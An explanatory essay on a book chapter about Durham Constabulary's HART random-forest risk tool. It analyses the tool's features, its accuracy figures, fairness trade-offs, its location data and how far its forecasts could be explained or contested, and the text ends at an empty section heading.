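# "Machine Decisions and Human Consequences": Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini on the HART police risk tool

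## What the chapter argues and the background it needs

*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, by Teresa Scantamburlo, Andrew Charlesworth and Nello Cristianini, is a book chapter about computer programs that make or support official decisions about people. Its main example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used to forecast whether people it had arrested would offend again within two years. All three authors were then at the University of Bristol, Scantamburlo and Cristianini in computer science and Charlesworth in law. They posted a preprint in November 2018 and revised it in April 2019. Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2019 in *Algorithmic Regulation*, edited by Karen Yeung and Martin Lodge.

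Much of the chapter explains the technology to non-specialists, because the authors think policymakers cannot judge the social effects of these programs without a rough grasp of how they work. The authors then ask what would make the technology's use legitimate.

### What HART was for

At the end of a suspect's first period of detention after an arrest, a custody officer decides whether to grant bail, keep the suspect in custody, prosecute, drop the matter or deal with it out of court. An arrest and the decision that follows make up a custody event. Sheena Urwin, Durham's head of criminal justice, explains in a master's thesis on HART, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016), that the existing aid for this decision was a "gravity matrix", which grades the present offence but does not predict what the suspect may do next. HART was meant to supply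 that prediction. For each custody event, it forecast one of three outcomes over the next 24 months. High risk meant a new serious offence such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, moderate risk meant a new non-serious offence, and low risk meant no new offence.

It is a bit unclear which decision the forecast was supposed to inform. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Urwin told a committee of MPs in December 2017 that the purpose was rehabilitation, "despite the narrative that appears to be out there around bail or custody". But HART's developers had done a lot to spread that narrative. An article from the University of Cambridge, whose criminologists built the tool with the force, opens with an officer at three in the morning choosing between bail and two days in a cell. Lawrence Sherman, one of those criminologists, suggested similar uses in the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help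 with custody decisions*. Scantamburlo and colleagues also present HART as support for custody decisions, and mention the rehabilitation scheme only in a footnote.

That scheme, Checkpoint, is the best-documented use of the tool. It offers an adult suspect a four-month contract instead of prosecution. Durham Constabulary's *Application for Goldstein Award*, an entry for a policing prize, says the suspect must not reoffend, must take part in a meeting or other restorative step if the victim wants one, must attend sessions with services for problems such as drugs or debt, and must do community work or wear a GPS tag. The suspect avoids a conviction by completing the contract, but can face the original prosecution if they break it.

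To qualify for Checkpoint, a suspect had to "score moderate on the forecasting model". A high-risk forecast therefore ruled out a programme that could have ended without a criminal record, as did a low-risk one if the rule is read literally. This is hard to reconcile with the developers' assurances that HART only advised. In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, which Urwin and HART's builder Geoffrey Barnes co-wrote, Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) promise that officers will keep their discretion and that the model "will not fetter the options available to them". That may well have been true of bail, but the force had made the forecast a condition of entry to Checkpoint.

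Durham also ran a randomised trial of Checkpoint with 356 moderate-risk people between August 2016 and April 2018. Durham Constabulary reports that 35% of the Checkpoint group reoffended within two years, against 48% of the comparison group. These figures are evidence about the programme more than about HART. Everyone in the trial had a moderate forecast, so the result cannot show whether the people HART excluded would have done just as well.

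Scantamburlo and colleagues say HART launched in May 2017, but the University of Cambridge says it was installed in mid-2016. The software was producing forecasts by that autumn, though Urwin describes hiding them from custody officers so that she could compare the officers' predictions with the model's. The tool was publicised in May 2017, when the BBC reported that the force was "preparing to go live" and Urwin expected officers to be using it within two or three months. It is unclear how this fits with a trial that had been recruiting people with moderate forecasts since August 2016. Perhaps the software screened suspects for the trial without showing officers the result.

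### How a classifier works

HART was a classifier, a program that assigns an item to one of several categories. The facts that go into the program are called features, and the categories are called labels. Scantamburlo and colleagues introduce the idea with a spam filter, where the features are the words in an email and the labels are "spam" and "ham" (legitimate mail). For HART, the features were mostly facts about a suspect's criminal history, and the labels were the three levels of risk.

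To build an email filter, for example, engineers choose the features, the labels and the general type of rule, such as a weighted sum of word frequencies, but they don't write the rule itself. They give a learning algorithm a large set of emails that people have already labelled, called the training data, and the algorithm searches rules of that type for one that does well on those examples. HART's rule was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote.

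To find out whether the rule is any good, engineers run it on labelled examples that played no part in training, the test data, and count the mistakes. Suppose a filter sorts 1,000 test emails, of which 100 are spam (the numbers are invented):

| | Really spam | Really ham |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter predicts spam** | 80 true positives | 40 false positives |
| **Filter predicts ham** | 20 false negatives | 860 true negatives |

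Sensitivity is the share of real spam that the filter caught, or 80 out of 100 (80%). Precision is the share of the emails it flagged that were spam, or 80 out of 120 (about 67%). Overall accuracy is the share of all emails it sorted correctly, which is 94%. A filter that let everything through would score 90%, so 94% is less impressive than it sounds. When one outcome is rare, as serious offending is, a tool can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on the cases people care about.

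The two kinds of mistake also differ in how harmful they are. Losing a genuine email is usually worse than seeing an unwanted one. Many classifiers with two labels compute a score and compare it with a cut-off, so engineers can move the cut-off to make one mistake rarer and the other more common. A stricter spam filter catches more spam but also blocks more real mail. Statistics can describe that trade-off, but somebody has to decide which error is worse. In policing, this means weighing harm to possible victims against harm to suspects.

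Good results on test data support a prediction about future performance only under three conditions, which Scantamburlo and colleagues spell out. The test set must be large enough, it must have played no part in training, and future cases must come from the same kind of source. The second condition is easier to break than it looks, because engineers who keep adjusting a classifier in response to its test results are in effect training it on the test. (An early sentence in the preprint has performance being estimated on the training set, which is at odds with this. The later passage is the one to follow.)

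### Correlation, and two meanings of "bias"

A classifier uses whatever features correlate with a label, whether or not they have anything to do with its cause. A spam filter, for example, relies on clues that often appear in spam rather than on what makes a message spam. This is a large part of why machine learning is useful, since shopping habits can help predict votes even when nobody can explain why.

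A clue can stop working. One cause is overfitting, where the algorithm learns a coincidence in its training examples that does not recur. Another is a change in the population. A filter that worked on emails from 1995 may fail on those from 2017. One of the chapter's examples is an imaginary pregnancy test based on people's email. Phrases such as "morning sickness" might well predict pregnancy in the general population but could fail completely for medical students, who write about morning sickness because they are studying it.

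This is a practical worry for a police force because offending, police priorities and recording habits all change. Barnes himself told the University of Cambridge that a human officer might adapt at once to a new emphasis on hate crime, while a model would need newer data. A classifier trained on arrests from 2008 to 2012 carries the patterns of those years into later decisions until somebody rebuilds it.

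The second warning is that "bias", which means prejudice in everyday speech, has several narrower meanings in statistics and computer science that imply no accusation. The bias of a coin is its probability of landing heads. A biased estimator is one whose average result differs from the true value, and statisticians sometimes prefer it because it gets close to that value faster as data accumulate. In machine learning, a bias is a preference that designers build in to narrow the search for a rule, such as a preference for simple rules over complicated ones. Some such preference is unavoidable, because a finite set of examples fits endless rules, and without a reason to favour some of them the algorithm has no basis for predicting new cases.

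So every classifier is biased in the technical sense, but this doesn't settle whether a given classifier is unfair. A deliberate and technically defensible preference can still harm particular people. HART's developers set it up to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it, so some suspects would have received a worse forecast than they deserved. Scantamburlo and colleagues also use "bias" in its everyday sense when they discuss how social prejudice gets into training data, so a reader has to check which sense they mean.

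### The argument from trust and distrust

The central argument begins with human officials. When a judge, a custody officer or a social worker decides whether someone will receive a benefit or bear a burden, the public expects that official to follow certain shared principles. Scantamburlo and colleagues name justice (which covers equality before the law and due process), lawfulness, and the protection of rights such as privacy and free expression. The public also expects that others can properly examine a decision if someone challenges it, so the whole system around the official has to be transparent and accountable.

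Most decisions never get that examination, because nobody has time to review every bail decision or benefit claim. The authors infer that legitimacy rests on two things. Citizens need rational grounds to trust that officials have absorbed the principles and apply them when no one is looking. They also need, in the preprint's words, "a meaningful ability to exercise distrust", which means being able to question and criticise decisions in a system open enough for this to have some effect. If either is badly weakened, people are likely to see the system as illegitimate.

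A custody officer is trained in the law and has some idea of what fairness demands, whereas a classifier applies a rule learnt from past examples. Such a rule can fit the past very well and still treat people in ways the principles forbid, which weakens the grounds for trust. Often people cannot interpret the rule either, so a suspect who wants to object has little basis for an objection, and this weakens the capacity for distrust. The authors claim only that there is "no guarantee" that a classifier will respect the principles, so a particular one might.

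This is why they think accuracy cannot be enough. An accurate hiring program might get its accuracy partly from applicants' gender, which employers are not supposed to consider. The authors want further assurances: that forbidden information stays out, that the system meets some definition of fairness chosen beforehand, that there is evidence of how it reached a decision, and that its operators keep it within the conditions for which it was designed and authorised. From this they arrive at four benchmarks for machine decisions about people:

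1. prediction accuracy;
2. fairness and equality before the law;
3. transparency and accountability;
4. informational privacy and freedom of expression.

Urwin argues in her thesis that human officials offer no guarantee either. She cites a review of 136 studies in which statistical forecasts were generally at least as accurate as expert judgement, with the experts ahead in only eight. She adds that custody officers may rely on stereotypes, or on one memorable case that went wrong, and reasonably asks whether their judgement is any less biased than a model's. But in those eight studies the experts usually had more information than the model, as officers did in Durham. HART used only the force's own records, while officers could consult national databases and draw on local knowledge.

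In any case, the reply is mostly about accuracy, but the argument from trust is about more than that. A suspect can ask an officer for reasons, and a court can test them. The value of this depends on how often it happens and how honest the reasons are, and the chapter has no evidence on either. Without such evidence, it cannot show that HART left suspects worse off than an officer's unaided judgement did. The argument does establish that a police force cannot settle the matter by publishing an error rate.

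The authors conclude that systems which can harm people's rights deserve "significantly greater regulatory scrutiny" (the preprint's wording) than systems that process objects. They admit this may sound like a truism, but answer that public bodies have been adopting the technology faster than anyone has been evaluating it. The line between people and objects is less clear than their conclusion implies, though.

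The software a social network uses to remove posts processes objects, as a spam filter does, but it also affects people's rights. Nick Pickles of Twitter told the same MPs who questioned Urwin that when his company's algorithms make mistakes, "we interfere with someone's free expression", as UK Parliament recorded. The relevant test is whether a system can damage someone's rights, whatever it sorts.

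Scantamburlo and colleagues present the four benchmarks as those most representative of public concern, not as the only possible or necessary ones. They accept that the benchmarks can conflict, so that a measure to protect privacy may make fairness harder to secure, and that no set of metrics captures every human value. They also concede that social scientists have long disputed what trust is, and that the chapter's brief discussion cannot do justice to that literature.

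That last concession matters because the four benchmarks follow only loosely from the idea of trust. Fairness corresponds to the principle of justice, the benchmark of privacy and free expression to the protection of rights, and transparency to the obligations on the system. But accuracy is not one of the starting principles, and lawfulness, which is one of them, has no benchmark of its own. The four are better read as a sensible checklist, drawn largely from existing debates about algorithms, than as requirements of the theory of trust and distrust.

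## How HART made its forecasts and how accurate they were

Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that to judge a classifier's accuracy, people need to know which measure a figure uses and what data it comes from. HART's published accuracy figures range from 34% to 98% depending on the measure and the data, and all of them were calculated correctly.

### Features, trees and votes

Barnes built HART from about 104,000 Durham custody events from 2008 to 2012. Each event had 34 features and one of the three labels, which depended on what happened in the following two years. In Urwin's list, 29 of the features describe the present arrest or earlier ones: the number and kinds of offences, the suspect's age at the first of each kind, and the time since the latest. The other five are age, gender, two codes for where the suspect lived and a count of police intelligence reports. If someone had no earlier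 serious offence, the database gave the time since the last one as 100 years, so that having none was treated like having one very long ago.

Only three of HART's features described the present offence: the number of offences, whether any was violent and whether any was a property offence. Urwin told the BBC that an arrest for murder would have an "impact" on the forecast, and ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* listed the seriousness of the alleged crime as a factor. But in the version Urwin tested, a single arrest for murder would have the same values for these features as a single arrest for common assault.

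A decision tree sorts events through a series of questions. It might first split events by whether the suspect has more than five earlier offences, then split each group by the suspect's age, and continue until every event reaches an end point with a label. The learning algorithm chooses the questions that best separate the labels in the training data. A single large tree tends to overfit, so a random forest uses many trees, each grown from a random selection of events and features. The trees then make different mistakes, some of which cancel out when their votes are combined. HART had 509 trees with one vote each, and the label with the most votes became the forecast. Oswald and colleagues put the total number of decision points at over 4.2 million, or about 8,000 per tree.

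One of Urwin's nine case studies shows how close a vote could be. Durham police arrested a 34-year-old man for drink-driving in 2013. He had five earlier offences on record, two of them violent, but had not been arrested for almost ten years. When Urwin later ran his details through HART, 115 trees voted high, 196 moderate and 198 low, so the forecast was low risk by two votes, although 311 of the 509 trees (61%) had voted for some kind of new offence. Another man in the case studies got the same forecast with 454 low votes. An officer who saw only the label would not have known that the first man's vote was much closer.

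Building a random forest also provides an estimate of its accuracy. Developers build each tree without some of the data, usually about a third, and can then test it on the events they left out. Pooling the results gives the out-of-bag estimate, which was 68.5% for HART.

Urwin warns that this is not a fully independent test, because events left out of one tree were used to build others. Repeat arrests are probably another problem. Each case in HART's data was a custody event, and two arrests of the same person a few months apart share most of their features. Their follow-up periods also overlap, so the same later offence may determine both labels. A tree could be trained on one of these events and tested on the other, which would make the estimate too high, though it is hard to say by how much.

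### The labels recorded arrests

Scantamburlo and colleagues describe a very dangerous error as one where a suspect forecast to be low risk "commits a serious offence in the next 2 years", and Urwin often writes the same way. But HART's labels came from the force's own custody records, so they record whether Durham police arrested the person again, and for what.

The two-vote forecast counted as a very dangerous error because police arrested the man 148 days later for arson with intent to endanger life and for wounding. Prosecutors charged him, and a court found him not guilty. In Urwin's other two examples of very dangerous errors, police arrested one suspect for rape and the other for sexual offences against a child, and took no further action in either case.

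Of the three examples of correct high-risk forecasts, two involved robbery arrests that police did not pursue, and the third involved a murder conviction. So only one of the six serious outcomes ended in a conviction, and Urwin had picked that case by hand. None of the four cases she drew at random ended in one. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, and a dropped case doesn't show that the suspect was innocent, especially with sexual offences, which are often hard to prove. Still, some of HART's "very dangerous" errors may have been correct forecasts about people who did nothing serious.

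The labels could also miss offending. One man with a high-risk forecast was labelled as having no new offence because he went to the police station voluntarily and was not arrested, even though he had accepted a caution for criminal damage. Urwin concedes that the man belonged in the moderate group. The labels also missed undetected crimes and crimes that led to an arrest by another force.

The data may also fail to account for time in prison. Scantamburlo and colleagues assume that the data cover only suspects whose later behaviour the police could observe, such as those on bail. Urwin, however, used every custody event from 2013, including those where the suspect stayed in custody, and mentions no adjustment for time spent locked up. Someone who spent most of the two years in prison had little chance to reoffend and so could have been labelled "low".

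Some of the features had the same weakness as the labels. Another suspect in the case studies had a previous murder offence on his HART record because police had once arrested him on suspicion of attempted murder, though they had taken no further action. HART gave him a high-risk forecast, and Durham police did not arrest him again in the next two years.

It is more accurate to say that HART forecasts arrests by Durham Constabulary, so every accuracy figure below measures agreement with arrest records, which are only a rough guide to who is dangerous.

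### Choosing which mistakes to make

HART's developers set it to overestimate risk because they thought it much worse to call a future serious offender low risk than to call a harmless person high risk.

One way to do this, which Scantamburlo and colleagues describe in a footnote, is to change the mix of outcomes in the training data. Serious outcomes followed about 11% of the events used to build HART. If the developers train each tree on a sample with a larger share of serious outcomes, the tree will label more people high risk. It will identify more of the people who are later arrested for a serious offence, but it will also produce more false alarms.

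Before Barnes built the model, senior members of the force helped to set the balance between cautious errors (forecasts that were too high) and dangerous errors (forecasts that were too low). Scantamburlo and colleagues, following Oswald and colleagues, call this a policy choice. In the construction data, HART made about two cautious errors for each dangerous one. A force that worried more about rating suspects' risk too high could have asked for a different ratio and got a different tool from the same records.

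Urwin wrongly presents this kind of weighting as unique to random forests. Moving the cut-off on a spam filter has much the same effect.

### The 2013 test

Because HART was not running in 2013, Urwin took all 14,882 custody events from that year, generated the forecasts the finished model would have made, and compared them with the next two years of records. The table shows each combination of forecast and outcome as a share of all events.

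| | Forecast high | Forecast moderate | Forecast low | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious offence followed** | 6.26% | 4.88% | 0.73% | 11.86% |
| **Only non-serious offence followed** | 10.01% | 32.53% | 5.81% | 48.35% |
| **No offence followed** | 2.23% | 13.55% | 24.02% | 39.79% |
| **All outcomes** | 18.49% | 50.95% | 30.55% | 100% |

The correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The 108 very dangerous errors make up the 0.73%, and the 332 very cautious errors make up the 2.23%.

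Most measures were worse than the out-of-bag estimates had suggested:

| | Construction data (out-of-bag) | 2013 validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Sensitivity, high risk | 72.6% | 52.75% |
| Sensitivity, moderate risk | 70.2% | 67.3% |
| Sensitivity, low risk | 65.3% | 60.35% |
| Precision, high risk | 48.5% | 33.8% |
| Precision, moderate risk | 70.2% | 63.8% |
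| Precision, low risk | 75.6% | 78.6% |

Accuracy fell most in the high-risk group, which the force cared about most. HART had forecast high risk in only about half of the cases where a serious arrest followed. About 1,820 of its roughly 2,750 high-risk forecasts were wrong, mostly because the later arrest was for something less serious.

The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* calls this an "independent validation study". The study used new events, but most readers would not consider it independent, because Urwin was a senior manager at the force, Barnes supervised the thesis, and the validation data came from the same code that Barnes had used to prepare the construction data. These connections don't make the figures wrong, and Urwin reports the unflattering figures in full.

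### Why accuracy fell

Urwin expected HART to lose some accuracy, since models usually do worse on new data. An earlier random forest for people on probation in the United States, which Barnes had tested with Jordan Hyatt, lost 8.3 percentage points of overall accuracy, compared with 5.7 for HART. Urwin also argues that offending had changed. Violent and sexual crimes were becoming a larger share of recorded crime in Durham, and HART's definitions treated nearly all sexual offences as serious.

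Scantamburlo and colleagues accept this and add, as a possible explanation, that the correlations HART learnt from the earlier years had become less informative. They also suggest that drawing data only from Durham's own systems might keep such problems under control. That seems too hopeful, because using one force's records protects against differences between places but not against change over time. All of the 2013 data came from Durham, and accuracy still fell.

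The rise in serious offending can't be the whole explanation either. It was small, with serious outcomes following 11.2% of events in the construction data and 11.9% in 2013. Sensitivity is the share of serious cases that were correctly forecast, so it need not fall just because there are more of them. Either the recorded characteristics of people arrested for serious offences had changed, or the original estimate was too high. Repeat arrests would help to explain an estimate that was too high, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

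Urwin takes some comfort from the shift in errors and says that HART became "more cautious" in response to the new conditions. But HART couldn't have responded to them, because a random forest's trees are fixed once it is built. The evidence for extra caution is also mixed. Across all three labels, cautious errors per dangerous error rose from 1.94 to 2.26, but in the high-risk group, false alarms per missed serious case fell from 2.8 to 2.2.

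Most of the additional missed cases had moderate forecasts. The share of all events with a moderate forecast and a serious outcome more than doubled, from 2.25% to 4.88%. (Urwin calls this a 54% increase, having divided by the new figure instead of the old one.) In 2013, almost one in ten people with a moderate forecast went on to a serious arrest, not far below the rate for everyone. The rate of very dangerous errors held steady, but it doesn't count serious outcomes that followed moderate forecasts.

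### The 98% and 88% claims

The BBC reported in 2017 that HART's low-risk forecasts had been accurate 98% of the time and its high-risk forecasts 88% of the time. ITPro repeated both figures, saying the predictions "were right". Both figures come from the 2013 test, but neither is the share of forecasts that were right.

The 98% is the approximate share of people with a low-risk forecast who did not have a serious outcome. The other 2.38% were the very dangerous errors. But a low-risk forecast meant no new offence at all, and 19% of the people who received one were arrested for something less serious, so the forecast was exactly right 78.6% of the time. Scantamburlo and colleagues correct the claim in a footnote, where they note that the 98% includes people who turned out to be moderate risk.

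They do not challenge the 88%, although it is the more misleading of the two figures. Of the people forecast as high risk, 12.06% had no new offence on record, which counted as "very cautious errors", so about 88% were arrested again for some offence. But a high-risk forecast meant a serious offence, and only 33.8% of those forecasts were correct. The BBC's readers could easily have thought that nearly nine in ten "high-risk" suspects went on to commit a crime like robbery or murder, when the figure was about one in three.

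Even when described correctly, both percentages need a comparison. Across all the 2013 events, 88.1% had no serious outcome, so choosing suspects at random and calling them safe would score 88% on the measure where HART scored 98%. Some new offence followed 60.2% of all events, against 88% of those with a high-risk forecast. HART's forecasts were clearly informative, but less impressive than "98% accurate" suggests. Suspects with a low-risk forecast had about a fifth of the average chance of a serious outcome, and those with a high-risk forecast had nearly three times the average.

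The University of Cambridge quotes Barnes as saying that the system was "98% accurate at avoiding this most dangerous form of error". This could also be misread as meaning that HART kept 98% of future serious offenders out of the low-risk group. That figure was about 94%, since 108 of the roughly 1,765 events with a serious outcome had a low-risk forecast.

### Better than what?

Scantamburlo and colleagues ask whether HART beats a trivial method, which is a good question, but the method they choose is too easy to beat. They imagine someone who guesses at random while using each label as often as it really occurs. The chance that guess and outcome match is then

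0.1186² + 0.4835² + 0.3979² ≈ 0.41,

or 41%, well below HART's 62.8%.

A better guesser would forecast moderate every time, because it is the most common outcome. It would be right 48.35% of the time, which cuts HART's lead from about 22 points to 14.5. It would also make no very dangerous errors, because it would never call anyone low risk. But it would be useless in a custody suite, because it would never identify a serious offender. Overall accuracy or the rate of very dangerous errors, quoted alone, is therefore a poor guide to how useful a tool is.

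Another, smaller problem is that "Machine Decisions and Human Consequences" concludes that HART has better sensitivity than the guesser after calculating only the guesser's overall accuracy. The conclusion is still right, because someone who assigned high-risk labels at random, as often as HART did, would catch 18.5% of the serious cases, while HART caught 52.75%.

Neither Urwin nor the chapter tests a simple rule, such as one based on age and the number of earlier offences, which could have come much closer to HART's accuracy. People with a low-risk forecast had on average fewer than one earlier offence on Durham's records, compared with 20 in the moderate group and 32 in the high-risk group. They were also older, at 34 on average against 25 for the high-risk group. If these two facts, which an officer can easily look up, account for most of HART's accuracy, it is hard to justify using 509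 trees. A later comparison found HART marginally better than the officers themselves, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*.

Scantamburlo and colleagues also note that, to the best of their knowledge, Urwin's study provides no receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve or area under the curve (AUC). A ROC curve shows how many real cases a classifier catches, and how many false alarms it raises, at every cut-off. The AUC summarises the curve in one number, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. HART had three labels rather than two, but Urwin's data included the number of high-risk votes for each event, so she could have drawn a curve for high risk against everything else. Without that curve, outsiders can see HART's performance only at the balance of errors Durham chose, and can't tell how many fewer people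 would have been wrongly forecast as high risk if the force had been willing to miss a few more serious cases.

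## Fairness, transparency, contestability and privacy

A classifier can have an acceptable overall error rate while most of its mistakes fall on one group of people. Scantamburlo and colleagues therefore treat fairness as a comparison between people who go through the same procedure. Anti-discrimination law often lists protected attributes, such as race, sex and religion, without defining discrimination exactly. Engineers need measures they can calculate, and the chapter describes several that a classifier usually can't satisfy all at once.

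### Measures of fairness and why they conflict

Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to receive a given label, such as equal proportions of men and women being labelled high risk. The chapter links this to equality of outcomes. A bad classifier can still satisfy demographic parity. For example, a police force could label the riskiest 20% of men and a random 20% of women high risk.

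Equal precision requires a high-risk label to prove correct equally often in each group, so that it means the same thing whoever receives it. (The chapter calls this calibration.)

Equal error rates require each group to have the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate, which is the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier wrongly flags. The chapter lists this measure twice, as "equalized odds" and as "error rate balance", and describes the two as complementary. For a classifier with two labels, they are the same condition. Equalized odds means equal sensitivity and equal specificity (the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier correctly does not flag). The false-negative rate is 1 minus sensitivity and the false-positive rate is 1 minus specificity, so groups with equal sensitivity and specificity also have equal error rates, and vice versa.

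Suppose a tool flags people as high risk in two groups of 1,000. In group A, 20% really go on to commit a serious offence, and in group B, 10% do. The tool has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a precision of 0.5 in both groups (the numbers are invented):

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who go on to offend | 200 | 100 |
| Offenders correctly flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Non-offenders wrongly flagged | 120 | 60 |
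| All non-offenders | 800 | 900 |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

A harmless person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label as a harmless person in group B, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. The general relationship, where *p* is the share of the group who really offend, is

false-positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × *p* / (1 − *p*).

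If sensitivity and precision are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false-positive rates must differ too. Letting the tool make more mistakes in group B could equalise them. At a false-positive rate of 15%, it would wrongly flag 135 people in that group, and its precision there would fall to 31%. Demographic parity also fails in the original example, since the tool flags 24% of group A and 12% of group B.

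The conflict disappears only if the groups offend at the same rate or the tool makes no mistakes of the relevant kind. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite several proofs of results like this, including one about risk assessment tools. They also cite the news organisation ProPublica, which analysed COMPAS, an American risk tool, and found more false positives among black defendants and more false negatives among white ones. A police force can't use mathematics to decide which kind of equality to prefer. It has to judge whether it is worse for a label to mean different things in different groups, or for harmless people in one group to face a higher chance of a bad label.

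### What the HART data show about groups

Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini draw no conclusion about HART's fairness because, they say, the validation study did not give the sizes of the protected groups. This isn't quite right for sex, since Urwin reports that men accounted for 77% of low-risk forecasts, 84% of moderate-risk forecasts and 94% of high-risk forecasts. Combined with the size of each forecast group, these percentages show that HART gave a high-risk forecast in about 21% of men's custody events and 7% of women's.

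So HART did not meet demographic parity between men and women. This is weak evidence of unfairness, because the men may well have had more serious outcomes. To compare precision or error rates, an outsider would need to know how many men and women in each forecast group were later arrested, and for what. Urwin had the records to work this out but did not publish the breakdown.

There is even less information about ethnicity. Urwin suggests that worries about racial bias may not apply in Durham, where 97% of people arrested were white. But a classifier can do badly on a small minority without anyone noticing. The chapter explains that an algorithm has fewer examples to learn from when a group is underrepresented. If 3% of the 2013 custody events involved people who weren't white, even a very high error rate among those roughly 450 events would barely change HART's overall accuracy.

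The force also stressed that race was not one of HART's features. Leaving it out doesn't guarantee fairness, since other features can carry much of the same information. An auditor would also need to know suspects' ethnicity to check whether error rates differ between ethnic groups, so protecting privacy can make fairness harder to achieve, as the chapter warns.

### Postcodes and Mosaic

Two of HART's features described where a suspect lived. One was the first part of the postcode, and the other was a code from Mosaic, a product of the credit reference company Experian that sorts households into social types by postcode, mainly for marketing.

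HART's developers described how such features could create a feedback loop, in a 2017 passage quoted in Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*. If police respond to forecasts by concentrating on the highest-risk postcodes, they will arrest more people there. Those arrests become outcomes in the data for the next version of the model, which rates the same postcodes as even riskier.

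The full feedback loop requires the force to use the forecasts to direct patrols, but HART was a tool for decisions after an arrest. Even without a loop, because HART's labels recorded arrests, any area that police watched more closely between 2008 and 2012 would have looked more dangerous from the start. Urwin accepts that biases build up at each stage of the justice system and replies that a forecasting model has to reflect reality, but HART's arrest data also reflected police decisions about which areas to watch.

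Mosaic codes group people by the wealth, and sometimes the ethnicity, of their neighbourhood, so two suspects with identical records could get different forecasts because of who lived near them. This objection is more serious than the criticism of Mosaic's language. Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on predictive policing, lists categories such as "Disconnected Youth", "Asian Heritage" and "Low Income Workers", the last of which Experian described as "heavy TV viewers". These descriptions are crude, but they could not have affected a forecast because a random forest uses only the code. HART also used only the 28 codes most common in County Durham, which may not have included every category on the list.

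The developers replied that no single feature decides a forecast, because a random forest combines many features across hundreds of trees. This is true, but a feature can affect the outcome without deciding it alone. One of Urwin's case studies was decided by two votes out of 509, and a different postcode could easily have changed more. The force had little reason to keep the location features unless they improved accuracy, which they could do only by changing some forecasts.

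Urwin's test is whether a feature's benefit outweighs any bias it causes, which seems right. Applying it would require building HART with and without the location features and comparing the results, which none of the four research questions in Urwin's thesis covers. Urwin reports a significant relationship between postcode and forecast, but the published statistic converts to about 0.23 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, so the relationship was modest. The statistic also doesn't isolate the effect of postcode, because people with long criminal records may live in some areas more than others.

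Durham then planned to remove the ordinary postcode, according to WIRED UK's *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*. That change alone would have left the Mosaic code in the model.

### Can anyone explain a forecast?

Scantamburlo and colleagues value transparency because it helps an organisation trace who was responsible for a failure and helps citizens understand and question decisions. They argue that publishing a classifier's code does little to help citizens, because most people can't read code and even experts often can't predict a program's behaviour from it.

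The chapter puts the number of decision points in HART at nearly 4.5 million, slightly more than the developers' own count. Either figure is far too large for a suspect to make sense of. A single forecast uses only a small part of the model, since each suspect's data follows one path through each tree. If the trees were perfectly balanced, that would be about 13 questions per tree, or some 6,600 in total, which is still too many for anyone to follow.

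"Machine Decisions and Human Consequences" also gives reasons for keeping a system secret, including the danger that people will change their behaviour to get a better result. That reason is weak for HART, because suspects can't change their age at first arrest or the number of earlier offences on their record. According to WIRED UK, Durham still refused to publish the code, saying that this would not be in the public interest and could undermine the research. It did offer to show the algorithm and its data to a regulator, who could have tested it properly.

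The chapter goes further and claims that nobody can explain an individual decision, even when it comes from a linear combination (a weighted sum of features). That claim is too strong. Suppose a tool adds 10 points for each arrest in the past two years and 20 points for any earlier serious arrest, then subtracts a point for every year of age over 18. A total of 40 or more means high risk. A 25-year-old with three recent arrests and an earlier serious one scores 30 + 20 − 7 = 43, and can see what counted and by how much. If one of the recent arrests was a recording error, the correct score is 33 and the high-risk label is wrong.

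Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini could answer that this shows only how the tool reached its result. The sum doesn't show why arrests predict later offending, or why a prediction should affect someone's liberty. If they mean that an explanation must show these things, they are right that the tool lacks one, but no statistical method could provide it. A suspect who wants to correct a mistake needs to see how the tool reached its result, and a short formula shows that. A formula with hundreds of overlapping features would be much less helpful, so simplicity matters as well as the type of model.

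Even a random forest allows some explanation, because an operator can change one fact and run the forecast again. For the man whose HART record showed a murder offence because of a dropped arrest, removing that entry and rerunning the forecast would have shown whether it made the difference. Changing one feature at a time can miss the effects of features in combination. But the chapter later describes other techniques for explaining a classifier's output, including simplified models and comparisons with similar cases, which are hard to reconcile with the claim that explanation is impossible.

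### Contestability

Contestability is the practical ability to learn of a decision, question it and have it reviewed. An explanation is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a forecast exists. The idea recurs in the chapter's discussion of distrust, public participation and human review, and the authors note that poor or badly educated people may lack the resources to challenge a system's mistakes. But contestability is not one of the four benchmarks, so the authors never test HART against it.

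ALGO-CARE, a checklist by Oswald and colleagues for police forces considering an algorithm, has a heading for contestability. The letters stand for advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. Under "challengeable", a force should consider how it will audit the tool after launch, including for bias, and how it will notify people when it uses the tool in deciding how to handle their case.

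These questions are useful but weaker than the heading suggests. Officials, rather than suspects, carry out audits. Suspects need to be notified before they can mount a challenge, but the entry contains nothing about how they could object, who would consider the objection or what would happen if it succeeded. Even the duty to notify applies only "as appropriate in the context of the tool's operation and purpose".

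The "explainable" entry is more demanding. It covers whether information is available about how each factor affects the outcome, as with the gravity matrix that officers already used. This standard would have been hard for HART to meet, even though two of the people who wrote the checklist had developed the tool.

It is unclear whether Durham told suspects about their forecasts. Fair Trials raises the question without answering it. Officers read a script to people invited to join Checkpoint, but people with a high-risk forecast, who had the most reason to object, would not have been invited and might never have known that a forecast had affected their case.

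### The law in 2026

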